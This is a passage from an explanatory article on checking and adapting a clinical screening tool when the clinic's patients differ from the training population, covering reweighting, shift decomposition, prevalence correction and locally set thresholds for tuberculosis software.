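The source error rate is 20%. The weighted estimator multiplies each source error by how common that kind of person is at the clinic relative to the source, which gives (120 × 0.3125 + 80 × 1.25) / 500 = 27.5%. With many features, the analyst can't count matching records and instead fits a model for p(x), the probability that a record with features x comes from the source rather than the clinic. Estimating the weight as w(x) = (1 − p(x)) / p(x) is a form of density-ratio estimation.

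An analyst can also fit a model h(x) that predicts the tool's error for a person with features x, and average its predictions over the clinic's records. Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift*, combine the two approaches in a doubly robust estimator:

estimate = (1 / number of target records) × [sum over target records of h(x) + sum over source records of w(x) × (error − h(x))]

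The second sum corrects errors in h. If h wrongly predicts a 20% error rate for everyone, the first sum contributes 20% and the second contributes (800 × 0.3125 × (−0.05) + 200 × 1.25 × 0.20) / 500 = 7.5%, so the total is again 27.5%. If h is right but the weights are wrong, the second sum is zero on average and the estimate is still right. If both are wrong, the estimate is generally biased. The researchers confirmed this pattern in simulations, where the unadjusted source estimate was 12% too low.

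They then applied the method to lung cancer screening. They fitted a model to predict a lung cancer diagnosis within six years, using half of the 25,825 records from the CT arm of the National Lung Screening Trial, and kept the other half for testing. The target population was everyone in the United States who met the trial's entry criteria, a group less educated and more ethnically diverse than the participants. A national health survey, NHANES, supplied the features of 189 such people but did not record whether they were later diagnosed with lung cancer.

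The measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for cancer, 0 for none). Lower scores are better. The estimates were 0.052 with weighting and 0.049 with either the error model or the doubly robust method. The unadjusted score from the trial's own test records was substantially lower, which made the model look better than it probably is in the wider population. Weighting was the least precise method, with a standard error of 0.0075 compared with 0.0067 for the doubly robust method.

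The close agreement between the three estimates is weak evidence that they are right, since all three depend on the same assumptions. The researchers also split the trial data into an artificial source and target with known outcomes. The three methods came close to the true score, but the researchers had constructed the split to satisfy the main assumption. The Brier score is of little use to a clinic choosing whom to refer. To estimate sensitivity, the clinic would divide the weighted number of cases above the threshold by the weighted number of all cases.

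These methods require every kind of person in the target to have some chance of appearing in the source, which an analyst can partly check by comparing features. They also assume covariate shift, which nobody can test without target outcomes. Under other kinds of shift, the analyst would need different weights. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) reports that controlling for the outcome made performance comparable across groups only under label shift, and only if the model did not use group membership.

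Instead of testing the assumption, an analyst can work out how wrong the answer would be if it failed. *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh, 2023) does this by multiplying every person's odds of the outcome by e^η. At η = 0, the assumption holds. A positive η means that people in the target are at higher risk than source people with the same features, and a negative η means that they are at lower risk. The data can't reveal η, so the analyst picks the value at which the average adjusted risk among the target records equals a plausible prevalence.

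Their example is a model that predicts death within ten years of heart bypass surgery. They fitted it to patients who had declined to join a randomised trial and applied it to patients who had joined. The death rate among those who declined was 18.6%, and they considered rates from half to double that for those who joined. Across those rates, the odds multiplier ran from 0.39 to 3.5 and the estimated Brier score from 0.11 to 0.27. Much of the variation in the Brier score comes from the prevalence, since giving everyone the true average risk would score 0.08 at the lowest rate and 0.23 at the highest. A clinic with a good prevalence survey could use a much narrower range of rates. *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (2024) applies the same adjustment to sensitivity, which can then be estimated without individual outcomes if the prevalence is known.

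Using a single multiplier for everybody assumes that the shift is the same in every group. If the clinic's older patients have a raised risk and its younger ones don't, as can happen under group-label shift, the analysis needs a multiplier for each group.

### Synthetic test records

Another way to measure performance in a small subgroup is to test the tool on artificial patients. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) call their version 3S-Testing. They train a generative model on real test records that the tool has not seen, and fix the attributes that define the subgroup. They then draw many records from the model and measure the tool's performance on them. Repeating this with several independently trained generators gives an interval around the estimate. The procedure can reduce the noise from having few records because the generator learns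 patterns from the whole dataset and applies them to the subgroup.

On five medical and financial datasets, the synthetic records generally gave better estimates of accuracy in small subgroups than the real test records alone. For groups defined by two features, such as young women, the average error was 11.9 points with the synthetic records and 20.3 with the real ones. An error of 12 points is still nearly as large as the 15-point drop in sensitivity, from 90% to 75%, that the clinic wants to detect.

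The researchers also estimated how models trained on US prostate cancer patients would perform on British ones, using only a few features of the British patients. The estimates were off by 2.3 points on average, compared with 25.8 points when assuming the US accuracy would carry over, and 20 to 25 points for three methods that used all the British patients' unlabelled features. However, the researchers had balanced both datasets so that half the patients had died, which removed any difference in prevalence.

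When a tool is tested on artificial records, the generator's mistakes can distort its measured performance. A generator trained on only ten cases over 70 may give older cases the strong blood-marker signal of younger ones. The tool would then detect most of the artificial cases and appear to have 90% sensitivity, even if it misses a quarter of the real ones. An adapted tool trained on records from the same generator could appear to perform even better, because its training and test data would share the same errors.

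These errors were unpredictable in an experiment by van Breugel and colleagues. Their best generator misjudged accuracy by 0.3 points in a racial group that made up 86% of the data and by 17.6 points in one that made up 9%, but by only 1 to 3 points in three smaller groups. Two other types of generator were wrong by 16 to 38 points, although one scored only slightly worse than the best one on the usual measures of similarity to real data. With fewer than ten real records, the intervals spanned 10 to 20 points. An interval from several generators may also be too narrow, since they all learn from the same few records and can have the same error. Synthetic records are therefore useful for finding subgroups that deserve a real study, but a poor basis for approving a tool.

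### An acceptance test for an adapted tool

Before adopting an adapted tool, the clinic should test it on labelled patients that it did not use for the adaptation. If a clinic sets the threshold so that the tool detects exactly 45 of its 50 cases, or 90%, the sensitivity on new patients will average about 88%, and roughly one such clinic in twenty will end up below 80%. Comparing several adaptations and keeping the best one makes the estimate even more optimistic. Steingrimsson and colleagues likewise estimate importance weights only from the training part of the data. Cross-validation makes better use of the labels by rotating records between adapting and testing, but each rotation must repeat the whole adaptation, including the choice between methods.

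Riley, Archer and colleagues advise that the validation data should represent the people and setting the tool is meant for. For the clinic, this means finalizing the adapted tool first, then testing new patients regardless of their score.

The clinic should then run the old and new versions on the same people. Suppose the unadapted tool detects 38 of 50 new cases and the adapted one detects 45. Both detect 37 of the cases, the adapted tool alone detects another eight, and the unadapted tool alone detects one. The improvement is 14 percentage points, with a confidence interval of about 3 to 25. If the clinic had tested each version on a separate group of 50 cases and found the same detection rates, the interval would run from just below zero to 28, and the result would be inconclusive. The paired design is more precise because the 41 cases on which the versions agree add no noise to the comparison.

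The clinic can use the same patients to count any extra false alarms after adapting the tool. It should decide in advance how many it will accept for each extra case found. If it uses the nine-to-one ratio that doctors often accept for ovarian tumours, the seven extra cases justify up to 63 more false alarms among the 450 people without the disease. It should measure these errors directly, even if the adaptation was meant to improve something else. In Roy and colleagues' synthetic tests, fitting a separate calibration to each group made the scores better calibrated but reduced the gap in error rates in only 19 of 48 runs.

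A change that helps one group can harm another. If the developers want to release the adapted version to all their users, they need to check it on younger adults, using source records kept out of the fitting. Within the clinic, the tool may improve for people over 70 overall but get worse for women or for people over 85. Riley, Archer and colleagues recommend checking performance in key subgroups, such as ethnic groups. With only 50 cases in total, these checks can detect only large harms, so the clinic should update them as new labels arrive.

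Checks need to continue after launch because the patients, the equipment and the treatment of the disease can change. The clinic can track the share of people referred and the positive predictive value of those referrals without extra tests, but neither is a good guide to missed cases. Testing a continuing random sample of low scorers is better. If the clinic tests one in ten of them, it should find about 10 missed cases per 10,000 people screened if sensitivity is still 90%, and about 25 if it has fallen to 75%.

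Some monitors automate this by adding up deviations from expected performance and raising an alarm when the total crosses a limit. Roy and colleagues tested one on gaps in error rates between synthetic patient groups. False alarms and missed changes depended far more on which random sample of patients the monitor received than on the disease. A limit that worked for one sample often failed for another, so a clinic using such a monitor should set the limit on its own patients' data and allow for some false alarms.

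## Finding out which kind of shift is present

A test on the clinic's own patients may show that the tool does badly there but not why. The cause determines whether the clinic can simply correct the scores, needs the developers to reweight the training data, or has to collect new labelled records.

### Comparing the features

The easiest check doesn't require outcome data. The clinic combines source records with its own, labels each one by origin, and trains an ordinary classifier to predict the origin from the features. It then measures the classifier's AUC on held-out records. An AUC near 0.5 means that the classifier can't distinguish the two populations, and an AUC near 1 means that they hardly overlap.

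The classifier also shows which features differ most. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, trained a model to predict employment on census records of people aged 25 or under and applied it to the general population. As expected, age was the most important feature in their source-target classifier.

If the clinic compares its patients with all source adults, age alone gives an AUC of about 0.975, which only confirms that the patients are older. Comparing them with the source population's over-70s shows whether they are typical for their age. Even then, a high AUC doesn't mean the tool will fail, because the difference may lie in features that barely affect the score.

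A difference in features also does not show which kind of shift caused it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people over 70 in the source data have the disease, and that a blood marker is high in 80 of them and in 320 of the other 900. The risk is then 20% for people with a high marker and 3.3% for the rest. At the clinic, 50% of patients have a high marker, compared with 40% in the source data. If the risk at each marker level is the same as before (covariate shift), the clinic's prevalence is 11.7%. If the marker is high in the same share of cases and of non-cases as before (label shift), the prevalence is 32.5%. The unlabelled records fit both explanations equally well, but a prevalence survey could distinguish them.

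A survey may not be enough to detect concept shift. Suppose 40% of the clinic's patients have a high marker, as in the source, and a survey finds the same 10% prevalence. The risk could still be 20% for patients with a high marker and 3.3% for the rest, or it could be 10% for both groups, which would make the marker useless. The features and prevalence would be the same in either case, so collecting more unlabelled records doesn't help. Reference tests on 200 patients with a high marker would help, because the clinic would expect about 40 cases if the risks were unchanged and 20 if the marker were useless.

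### Splitting the loss of accuracy

With some labelled target records, the clinic can estimate how much of the extra error comes from a change in X and how much from a change in Y given X. Cai and colleagues call their method for this DISDE (distribution shift decomposition). It compares the two populations only on the kinds of people that both contain, because nobody can compare risks for people who appear in just one of them. If p(x) is the density of features in the source and q(x) the density in the target, the shared density is

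s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

If p and q are the densities of the source and target populations, the density proportional to pq/(p + q) is high only where both populations have many people. To average over it, the analyst weights each source record by q/(p + q) and each target record by p/(p + q). These weights never exceed 1, whereas the importance weight q/p can be very large for a few records.

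The source-target classifier supplies the weights. Let π be its estimated probability that a record comes from the target, and α the target's share of the pooled records. Up to a constant factor, the weights are

source weight = π / [(1 − α)π + α(1 − π)]

target weight = (1 − π) / [(1 − α)π + α(1 − π)]

In the earlier kidney-disease example, 20% of source patients and 50% of the clinic's patients had kidney disease. The source error rates were 15% for patients without it and 40% for patients with it. Suppose the clinic now gives all 500 of its patients the reference test and finds error rates of 20% without kidney disease and 52% with it, or 36% overall. Under the shared density, 68% of patients do not have kidney disease and 32% do.

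| Error rates taken from | Mix of patients | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Source | 20.0% |
| Source | Shared | 22.9% |
| Clinic | Shared | 30.1% |
| Clinic | Clinic | 36.0% |

The error rate rises by 16 points. The change in Y given X accounts for 7.2 of them (the difference between the two middle rows), with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 12. The change in the mix of patients accounts for the other 8.8. This split is approximate because it depends on the mix used for the comparison. With the clinic's own mix, the change in Y given X would account for 8.5 points and the change in patient mix for 7.5.

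Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on shifts they had created. They trained an employment model in West Virginia without data on education, and its accuracy fell from 70% there to 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. DISDE attributed 6.3 points of the drop to a change in Y given X, with a standard error of about one point, and 2.1 points to a change in X. When the researchers added education to the features, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

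For the model trained only on people aged 25 or under, DISDE attributed about 17 points of the accuracy drop to a shift in the inputs (X), nearly all from kinds of people who were rare or absent in the source. Fitting a new model on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. In a milder version, where the training data included all ages but too many young people, reweighting was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

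A method that makes the source and target populations look alike can reduce one kind of shift while increasing another. Cai and colleagues examined a neural network for satellite images that learns features on which source and target are hard to tell apart. Compared with ordinary training, this cut the performance loss due to a shift in features from 7.4 points to 1.7. But the loss due to a change in the outcome given those features rose from about zero to 5.3 points, so the network did no better on the target images.

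DISDE's Y-given-X part is broader than concept shift, because a change in prevalence also changes P(Y | X). To check for label shift, Cai and colleagues suggest conditioning on the outcome instead of the features. For a screening tool, this means checking whether sensitivity and specificity are the same in both populations. DISDE applies only to measures that average a loss over people, such as the error rate, so it can't directly split a ratio such as positive predictive value. *Why Did the Model Fail?* treats the attribution as a cooperative game, which can divide the loss among several causes at once.

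### Finding the patients whose risk has changed

An estimate of 7 points for the clinic as a whole doesn't show which patients account for it. To find them, Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, fit one model to the source records and another to the target records, weighting both sets to the same shared distribution. They calculate how far apart the two models' predictions are for each person, then train a small decision tree to predict this gap from the features. The branch with the largest gap gives simple rules for identifying the patients on whom the models differ most.

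The researchers tested the method on models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. A model fitted to 20,000 records from California was about ten points less accurate in Puerto Rico, for which they had 4,000 records. The gap was largest in a group made up mainly of college-educated people who worked long hours in fields such as management, finance and education. The researchers suspected that language mattered in these jobs, since Puerto Ricans mainly speak Spanish. Adding English proficiency to the features cut the drop in accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same feature made no significant difference when they moved the model to South Dakota.

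Identifying the region also helped the researchers choose which records to label. When they added 250 labelled Puerto Rican records to the training data of five types of model, accuracy improved more if the records came from the region than if they were drawn at random.

A clinic with 50 cases will struggle to use this method. A flexible model fitted to so few cases can differ from the source model almost anywhere by chance, and Liu and colleagues saw two of their model types overfit small target samples. The clinic can guard against this by looking for the region in half of its patients and checking it in the other half. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, instead look first for subgroups with an unacceptably large loss of performance and then for the variables that explain it.

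### Testing the scores

If the tool outputs risk estimates, the clinic can also check for the kind of error that recalibration would fix. *One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough* (Ebrahim, El-Kotory and Hussein, 2026) divides a risk model's misfit into four parts.

| Part | What is wrong | Lightest repair |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | Risks are too high or too low overall | Shift everyone's log-odds by the same amount |
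| Slope | Risks are too extreme or too modest | Rescale the log-odds as well |
| Link | The relation between score and risk is curved | Fit a flexible curve to the score |
| Covariate | People with the same score have different risks | Revise the model |

Recalibration applies one formula to every score, so two people with the same old score get the same new one. Suppose 400 of the clinic's patients have a predicted risk of 10%. Half have kidney disease, and 30 of those (15%) have the disease that the tool screens for. Among the other half, 10 (5%) have it. The observed rate across all 400 is 10%, so a calibration plot shows no error at this score. Recalibration can't separate the two groups, so the model has to change how it uses kidney disease to predict risk.

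Label shift multiplies everyone's odds by the same number, so it appears as an intercept error in a tool that was well calibrated before. But misfit can also appear when P(Y | X) hasn't changed, for example if the model was always wrong about older people. The clinic can check this by running the same tests on people over 70 from the source population whose records the developers did not use to fit the model. The training records are unsuitable because fitting a logistic model forces the intercept and slope errors to zero on the data used to fit it, whether or not the model is correct.

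Each of the four parts has its own tests, which check whether the differences between outcomes and predicted risks follow a particular pattern. Running them all separately would raise the chance of a false alarm, so Ebrahim and colleagues report a part only if every combination of parts that includes it also gives a significant result. The clinic then makes the repair for whichever reported part is lowest in the table.

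In simulations with 1,000 new patients, the procedure detected misfit among people with the same score in 96–100% of datasets. The widely used Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which groups patients by predicted risk, detected it in 46–58%. When only the intercept was wrong, the procedure identified the right repair in 92% of datasets. A slope error was harder to isolate, and in 14% of datasets the tests also falsely detected covariate misfit.

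The method is less reliable for a tool that is badly miscalibrated in its new setting, because a large error of one kind can hide an error of another kind or be mistaken for one. Ebrahim and colleagues recommend using half of the patients to choose and make the repair, then testing the repaired model on the other half. On intensive-care data, the second test revealed misfit within patient groups that the first test had missed.

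Splitting the data this way makes it harder for a small clinic to detect errors. By their formula, 500 patients with an average predicted risk of 10% give an 80% chance of detecting an overall error of about 3.8 percentage points. With 250 patients, the error would have to be about 5.3 points for the same chance of detection.

### Separating a group from its age and prevalence

A subgroup can have different error rates because its members are younger or healthier than everyone else, even if the tool treats similar people in the same way. Test-set resampling checks for this by redrawing the test records with replacement so that the groups match on such characteristics.

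Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, applied it to two public datasets of about 43,000 patients each, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. They chose one threshold per model to give a 20% false-positive rate overall. One label the models predicted was "no finding", meaning an X-ray without an abnormality. A false positive for this label is an abnormal X-ray that the model marks as clear.

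On MIMIC-CXR, the false-positive rate for this label was 25% for Black patients, 19% for White patients and 17% for Asian patients. But Black patients were on average two to five years younger than the others, and 38% of their X-rays had no finding, compared with about 30% for the other groups. After the researchers matched the groups on age and prevalence, the rates were 21%, 20% and 19%, and on CheXpert the gap disappeared. Models trained on one dataset and tested on the other had similar gaps before matching, which also suggests that the make-up of the test data was responsible. A change in prevalence alone would not alter false-positive rates, so age probably mattered more.

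For fluid around the lungs, the gap in sensitivity remained after matching. On CheXpert, the models' sensitivity was 71% for Black patients and 77% for White patients before matching, and 72% and 78% afterwards. The false-positive rate was also lower for Black patients, so most of the gap comes from their lower scores, which a different threshold could offset. However, the AUC after matching was also slightly lower for Black patients, at 0.85 compared with 0.87 for White patients.

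Resampling can't correct wrong labels. If doctors systematically miss a condition in one group, the matched test set contains the same mistakes. Drawing the same records repeatedly also adds no new patients. The confidence intervals for Black patients were much narrower after matching, probably because the calculation treated repeated copies as separate scans. Even if age explains a gap, the model will continue to mark 25% of Black patients' abnormal X-rays as clear on data like MIMIC-CXR until someone changes the threshold.

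### How common each kind is

Liu and colleagues also measured how often real shifts change the relation between features and outcome. Their benchmark, WhyShift, uses five datasets. Three come from the US census and cover income, moving house and public health insurance, and the other two cover taxi journeys and road accidents. They compared 22 algorithms in more than 86,000 configurations. Seven settings, each with one source population, gave 169 pairs of source and target, most of them pairs of US states.

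For each pair, they used DISDE to split the loss of accuracy of a tree-based model, XGBoost. Among the pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, changes in Y given X accounted for more than half of the drop in 87.2% and more than 60% of it in 70.2%. These percentages exclude the pairs among the 169 with smaller drops. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a revised version, covers eight datasets and 172 pairs and again finds that changes in Y given X are the most common. Algorithms designed to be robust to shift did no better than ordinary ones.

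Moving a model between demographic groups gave a very different result. Liu and colleagues took five standard datasets, including a census dataset called Adult, a health survey called BRFSS and COMPAS, which contains criminal justice records. In each, they trained a model on the largest sex-and-race group and tested it on the smallest. In Adult, for example, these were white men and non-white women. They then calculated the relative regret:

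relative regret = (error rate of the majority's model in the small group / error rate of the best model for that group) − 1

If the majority's model misclassified 21% of the small group and the best model for that group misclassified 20%, the relative regret would be 5%. Relative regret was small in all five datasets, so the relation between features and outcome was largely the same across these groups. Fitting a separate model for the smallest group would have improved its accuracy only a little.

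That does not show that the models worked well for the smallest group, since even the best available model may perform poorly. The error rate can also hide failures that matter in screening. At 2% prevalence, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 75% raises the error rate by only 0.3 percentage points.

The difference between places and demographic groups probably comes from what the features leave out. Liu and colleagues suggest that economic and political conditions, which the census records omit, vary between states. People of different sexes and races in the same data are more likely to share those conditions. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) explains that if an unrecorded variable affects both the features and the outcome, a change in how common it is can alter P(X), P(Y), P(X | Y) and P(Y | X) together. A feature that partly stands in for the missing variable,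 as English proficiency may have done in Puerto Rico, can then help.

WhyShift's 169 pairs include no medical datasets, so its 87.2% figure is not an estimate for screening tools. Medical records have similar gaps, such as lifestyle and income, and the eFalls score failed for people with a learning disability because its features did not include that condition. Images may have fewer of these gaps. Liu and colleagues argue that images usually contain most of the information needed to label them, though this holds best when people assign the label by looking at the image. In tuberculosis screening, the label comes from a separate test, and early disease may leave little trace on an X-ray.

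Some of the changes in the census data may also be easier to correct than they appear from the figures. About 41% of Californians in the income data earned more than $50,000, compared with 11% of Puerto Ricans. DISDE counts the effect of such a difference as a change in Y given X, even if it is pure label shift, which a prevalence correction could fix. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), whose tasks include healthcare, also links the size of the performance loss to changes in how common the outcome is.

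If the clinic's patients are ordinary over-70s from the source population and age is one of the features, the closest match among these experiments is a WhyShift setting in which Liu and colleagues moved an income model from mostly younger to mostly older Californians. Accuracy fell by 11.2 points, and DISDE attributed none of the drop to a change in Y given X. Models that were more accurate on the source data also tended to be more accurate on the target data, so source accuracy was a useful guide to choosing a model. If the patients come from another region, the experiments on pairs of states are a closer match. There the link between source and target accuracy was often weak, so a clinic would need its own labelled patients to choose between tools.

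## Moving the threshold and correcting for prevalence

If the clinic's population differs from the source population only in how common the disease is, the clinic can correct the tool's predicted risks with one multiplication, without access to the model or the training data. If the tool reports an abnormality score instead of a risk, as tuberculosis software does, the clinic can move the threshold. Neither adjustment makes the tool better at distinguishing older people who have the disease from those who don't.

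### Multiplying the odds

Label shift changes only the prior odds in Bayes' rule, so the correction swaps the source prior odds for the target's:

target odds given x = source odds given x × (target prior odds / source prior odds)

When prevalence rises from 2% to 10%, the odds are multiplied by (10/90) / (2/98) = 5.44. A patient with a reported risk of 5% has odds of 5/95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 5.44 gives odds of 0.287, which is a risk of 0.287/1.287, or 22%. Similarly, a 1% risk becomes 5% and a 50% risk becomes 84%. *Unsupervised Recalibration* (Ziegler and Czyż, 2019) gives the equivalent rule for a tool with several outcomes, which multiplies each outcome's probability by the ratio of its target prevalence to its source prevalence, then rescales the results to add up to one.

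The factor is the same for everybody, so the ranking of patients and the AUC don't change. Suppose the clinic wants to refer everyone with a risk of at least 10%. It can correct the risks and use a threshold of 10%, or leave them uncorrected and use a threshold of 2%, because an uncorrected risk of 2% corresponds to a corrected risk of 10%. The clinic refers the same people either way. Doing both would correct for prevalence twice.

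The source prevalence in the formula is the prevalence among the training records, which may differ from the prevalence in the population they came from. If the developers trained the tool on equal numbers of cases and non-cases, the source prior odds are 1, and a reported risk of 50% corresponds to a risk of 10% at the clinic.

### Estimating prevalence without labels

A survey of comparable patients is the simplest way to get the target prevalence. Without one, the clinic can estimate it from the scores of its own untested patients. Averaging the reported risks gives the wrong answer, however many patients the clinic has. Ziegler and Czyż prove that, under label shift, this average understates any change in prevalence for any imperfect tool with two outcomes.

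Suppose the tool reports only two risks, taken from the table of 100,000 adults: 8.4% for people above the threshold and 0.25% for people below it. If its sensitivity is still 90% and its specificity 80%, then 27% of the clinic's patients score above the threshold. The average reported risk is 0.27 × 8.4% + 0.73 × 0.25% = 2.5%, a quarter of the true prevalence of 10%.

The confusion-matrix method works backwards from the 27%. The clinic takes the tool's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) from source records that the developers held out, and counts the share of its own patients above the threshold. That share contains true cases and false alarms:

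share above = prevalence × Se + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for the prevalence gives

prevalence = (share above + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

which is (0.27 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70 = 10%. The method only needs a threshold, so it also works for scores that are not risks.

A weak tool has a small divisor, which makes the estimate unstable. With a divisor of 0.70, an error of one percentage point in the share above the threshold moves the estimated prevalence by 1.4 points. If sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, it would move by 5 points. Even with the better tool, the 95% interval is about 4% to 16% for 500 clinic patients and about 8% to 12% for 5,000. These intervals do not account for any error in the sensitivity and specificity.

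The expectation-maximisation (EM) method estimates the clinic's prevalence from the reported risks. The clinic starts by assuming that its prevalence equals the source prevalence. It corrects every patient's risk with the odds formula, averages the corrected risks, and takes the average as its new estimate of prevalence. It then corrects the original risks with the new estimate, averages again, and repeats these steps until the estimate stops changing. In the example, the estimate is 2.5% after the first round, 3.0% after the second, 7.7% after the tenth and 9.8% after the twentieth, and it settles at 10%.

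With only two possible risks, both methods give the same answer. With a full range of risks, EM can use more of the information in them than a count above one threshold, but it needs risks that were well calibrated in the source population. Ziegler and Czyż use a method between these two, dividing the scores into several bands and looking for the prevalence that best explains the number of patients in each band.

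### Checking the assumption

Both methods assume label shift. If healthy older people score higher than healthy younger people, the methods count the extra false positives as disease. Suppose specificity at the clinic is 60% instead of 80%. Then 45% of patients score above the threshold, and the confusion-matrix method estimates a prevalence of 36% instead of the true 10%. The correction factor becomes 27 instead of 5.4, which raises a reported risk of 5% to 59%.

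A prevalence survey would reveal this error. Without one, the clinic can check whether different parts of the score range give consistent results. Suppose the tool sorts people into three bands.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source cases | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Source non-cases | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Expected at the clinic if prevalence is 10% | 73% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Observed at the clinic | 73% | 22% | 5% |

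The share of patients in the low band implies a prevalence of 10%, but the share in the high band implies a prevalence of 0%. With 1,000 patients, this difference is far too large to be chance, so the scores have changed in some way that a change in prevalence can't explain.

Agreement between the bands is weaker evidence. If the tool scores people with old scars exactly as it scores people with the disease, every band gives the same inflated prevalence. Only reference tests on some of the clinic's patients can rule this out.

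### Prevalence that changes by group

Applying the same correction factor to everyone is wrong if prevalence has changed more in some groups than in others, or if the tool already uses the variable that defines the subgroup. If age is among its features, the tool's predicted risks for people over 70 already reflect their 10% prevalence in the source population. If the clinic's patients are typical of that group, the right factor is 1. If they come from a region where 15% of over-70s have the disease, the factor is (15/85) / (10/90) = 1.59, and a 5% risk becomes 8%. Comparing 15% with the overall source prevalence of 2% would wrongly raise the 5% risk to 31%.

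Teisseyre and Mielniczuk extend EM to estimate these group prevalences from unlabelled records, assuming group-label shift, described earlier. Their Conditional Probability Shift Model (CPSM) starts with two models fitted to the source data, one that predicts risk from all the features and one that uses only the grouping variables, such as age and sex. Each round corrects every target patient's risk with the factor for that patient's group, then updates the group prevalences by regressing the corrected risks on the grouping variables. With a single yes-or-no grouping variable, this is the same as running ordinary EM separately in each group. The group factors can reorder patients from different groups but not patients within the same group.

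They tested the method on the records of 33,166 intensive-care patients in MIMIC, a US hospital database. They sampled the source data so that a diagnosis was equally common above and below age 60, and the target data so that it was much more common among the older patients. The table gives the balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease when the source prevalence was 5%. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

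| Target prevalence in older patients | No correction | One prevalence (EM) | One prevalence per age group (CPSM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| 55% | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| 75% | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

The method of Chen, Zaharia and Zou, which also allows prevalence to change by group, outperformed CPSM in some settings. It was often better when the source prevalence was 20%, and usually slightly better when the underlying model was a neural network. CPSM was faster, taking about 90 seconds with a logistic regression model, compared with seven minutes for the other method.

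The shifts in this experiment are extreme, since few real subgroups have 15 times the source prevalence. Sampling by age and diagnosis also guarantees that the method's assumption holds. The results therefore support using group factors when the assumption holds, but provide little evidence of how often it holds between real hospitals.

### Which quantities carry over

A clinic that uses a tool's risk estimates unchanged assumes that predictive values carry over, so that people with the same result have the same risk in both populations. If it corrects for prevalence, it assumes instead that sensitivity and specificity carry over. Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen (2025), in *Transportability of Prognostic Markers*, argue that both assumptions are strong and that the choice should depend on why prevalence differs.

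Their model has a yes-or-no marker, such as a BRCA1 mutation, and an outcome, such as breast cancer. The outcome occurs when a person has a cause that every case requires, plus either the marker or an alternative cause. Predictive values carry over between populations if only the marker's frequency differs. In the example, breast cancer rates would then vary only because mutation rates do, which the researchers consider unrealistic. They found no simple pattern of changes in the causes that would keep both sensitivity and specificity fixed.

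In their worked example, all three causes become more common and the prevalence of the outcome rises from 47% to 62%. The table compares the true risks in the new population with the predictions from three methods.

| | Risk with the marker | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|
| True risk in the new population | 80% | 53% |
| Source risks unchanged | 75% | 38% |
| Source risks corrected for prevalence | 85% | 53% |
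| All three causes raised equally | 83% | 51% |

The last row shows the proportional-odds method, which the researchers proposed. The method uses the single odds ratio that produces the new prevalence when applied to the frequency of every cause. Here the ratio is 1.61.

They also simulated 10,000 pairs of populations for each of several patterns of change. Correcting for prevalence lost less information than leaving the risks unchanged in some patterns and more in others. When the three causes tended to rise and fall together, the correction generally helped, and the proportional-odds method did better still. The simulations used a single yes-or-no marker, and the proportional-odds method has not yet been shown to work on patient data. The researchers still recommend adjusting for prevalence before using a risk equation in a population with a different outcome rate, but warn that it won't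 always help.

Correcting the predicted risks is usually the better guess when the clinic's higher prevalence comes from something the tool doesn't record. The risks should stay as they are if the tool's features account for the higher prevalence, for example when the tool uses age and the patients are typical of people over 70.

For diagnostic markers, where the disease causes the test result, Sadatsafavi and colleagues reverse the model. Sensitivity and specificity then carry over to a new population if the other causes of a positive result, and whatever a case needs in order to test positive, are stable. Both conditions can fail for tuberculosis software. Scars from past tuberculosis make the X-rays of people without active disease look abnormal, and advanced HIV can make the X-rays of people with active tuberculosis look normal.

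### Setting a threshold from the number of tests

The same score can mean different things in different tuberculosis products. *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reviews a South African comparison of 12 products in which a threshold of 0.5 gave sensitivities from below 50% to 89%. An update can also shift a product's scores. In one product, the median score rose from 0.35 to 0.61 between versions, and keeping the old threshold cut specificity from 45.8% to 23.1%. Resetting the threshold brought sensitivity back to 90%, but the new version was then not significantly more specific than the old one. WHO recommends that programmes set the threshold locally.

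A programme can set the threshold according to the number of confirmatory tests its laboratory can run. Only the ranking of the scores matters then, so the programme doesn't need to know the prevalence. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how the charity Médecins Sans Frontières did this in Tondo, a crowded district of Manila, using CAD4TB, a program with scores from 0 to 100.

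The laboratory could take 30 referrals a day, and the mobile X-ray unit screened up to 87 people, so the team could refer at most about 35% of them. Before the software arrived, radiologists had referred 224 of 641 people, also 35%. The team ran the software on those 641 X-rays and found that the 224th-highest score was 27. They began with a slightly lower threshold of 25 to miss fewer cases, and planned to raise it if necessary.

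After two weeks, the software was referring 37.5% of people, so the team raised the threshold to 28. Over the next eight months, the software referred about a third of those screened. The team then used the test results to work out how many referrals a higher threshold would have avoided and how many cases it would have missed.

| Threshold raised | Tests saved | Cases missed | Tests saved per case missed |
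|---|---|---|---|
| From 28 to 32 | 402 | 7 | 57 |
| From 32 to 40 | 561 | 19 | 30 |
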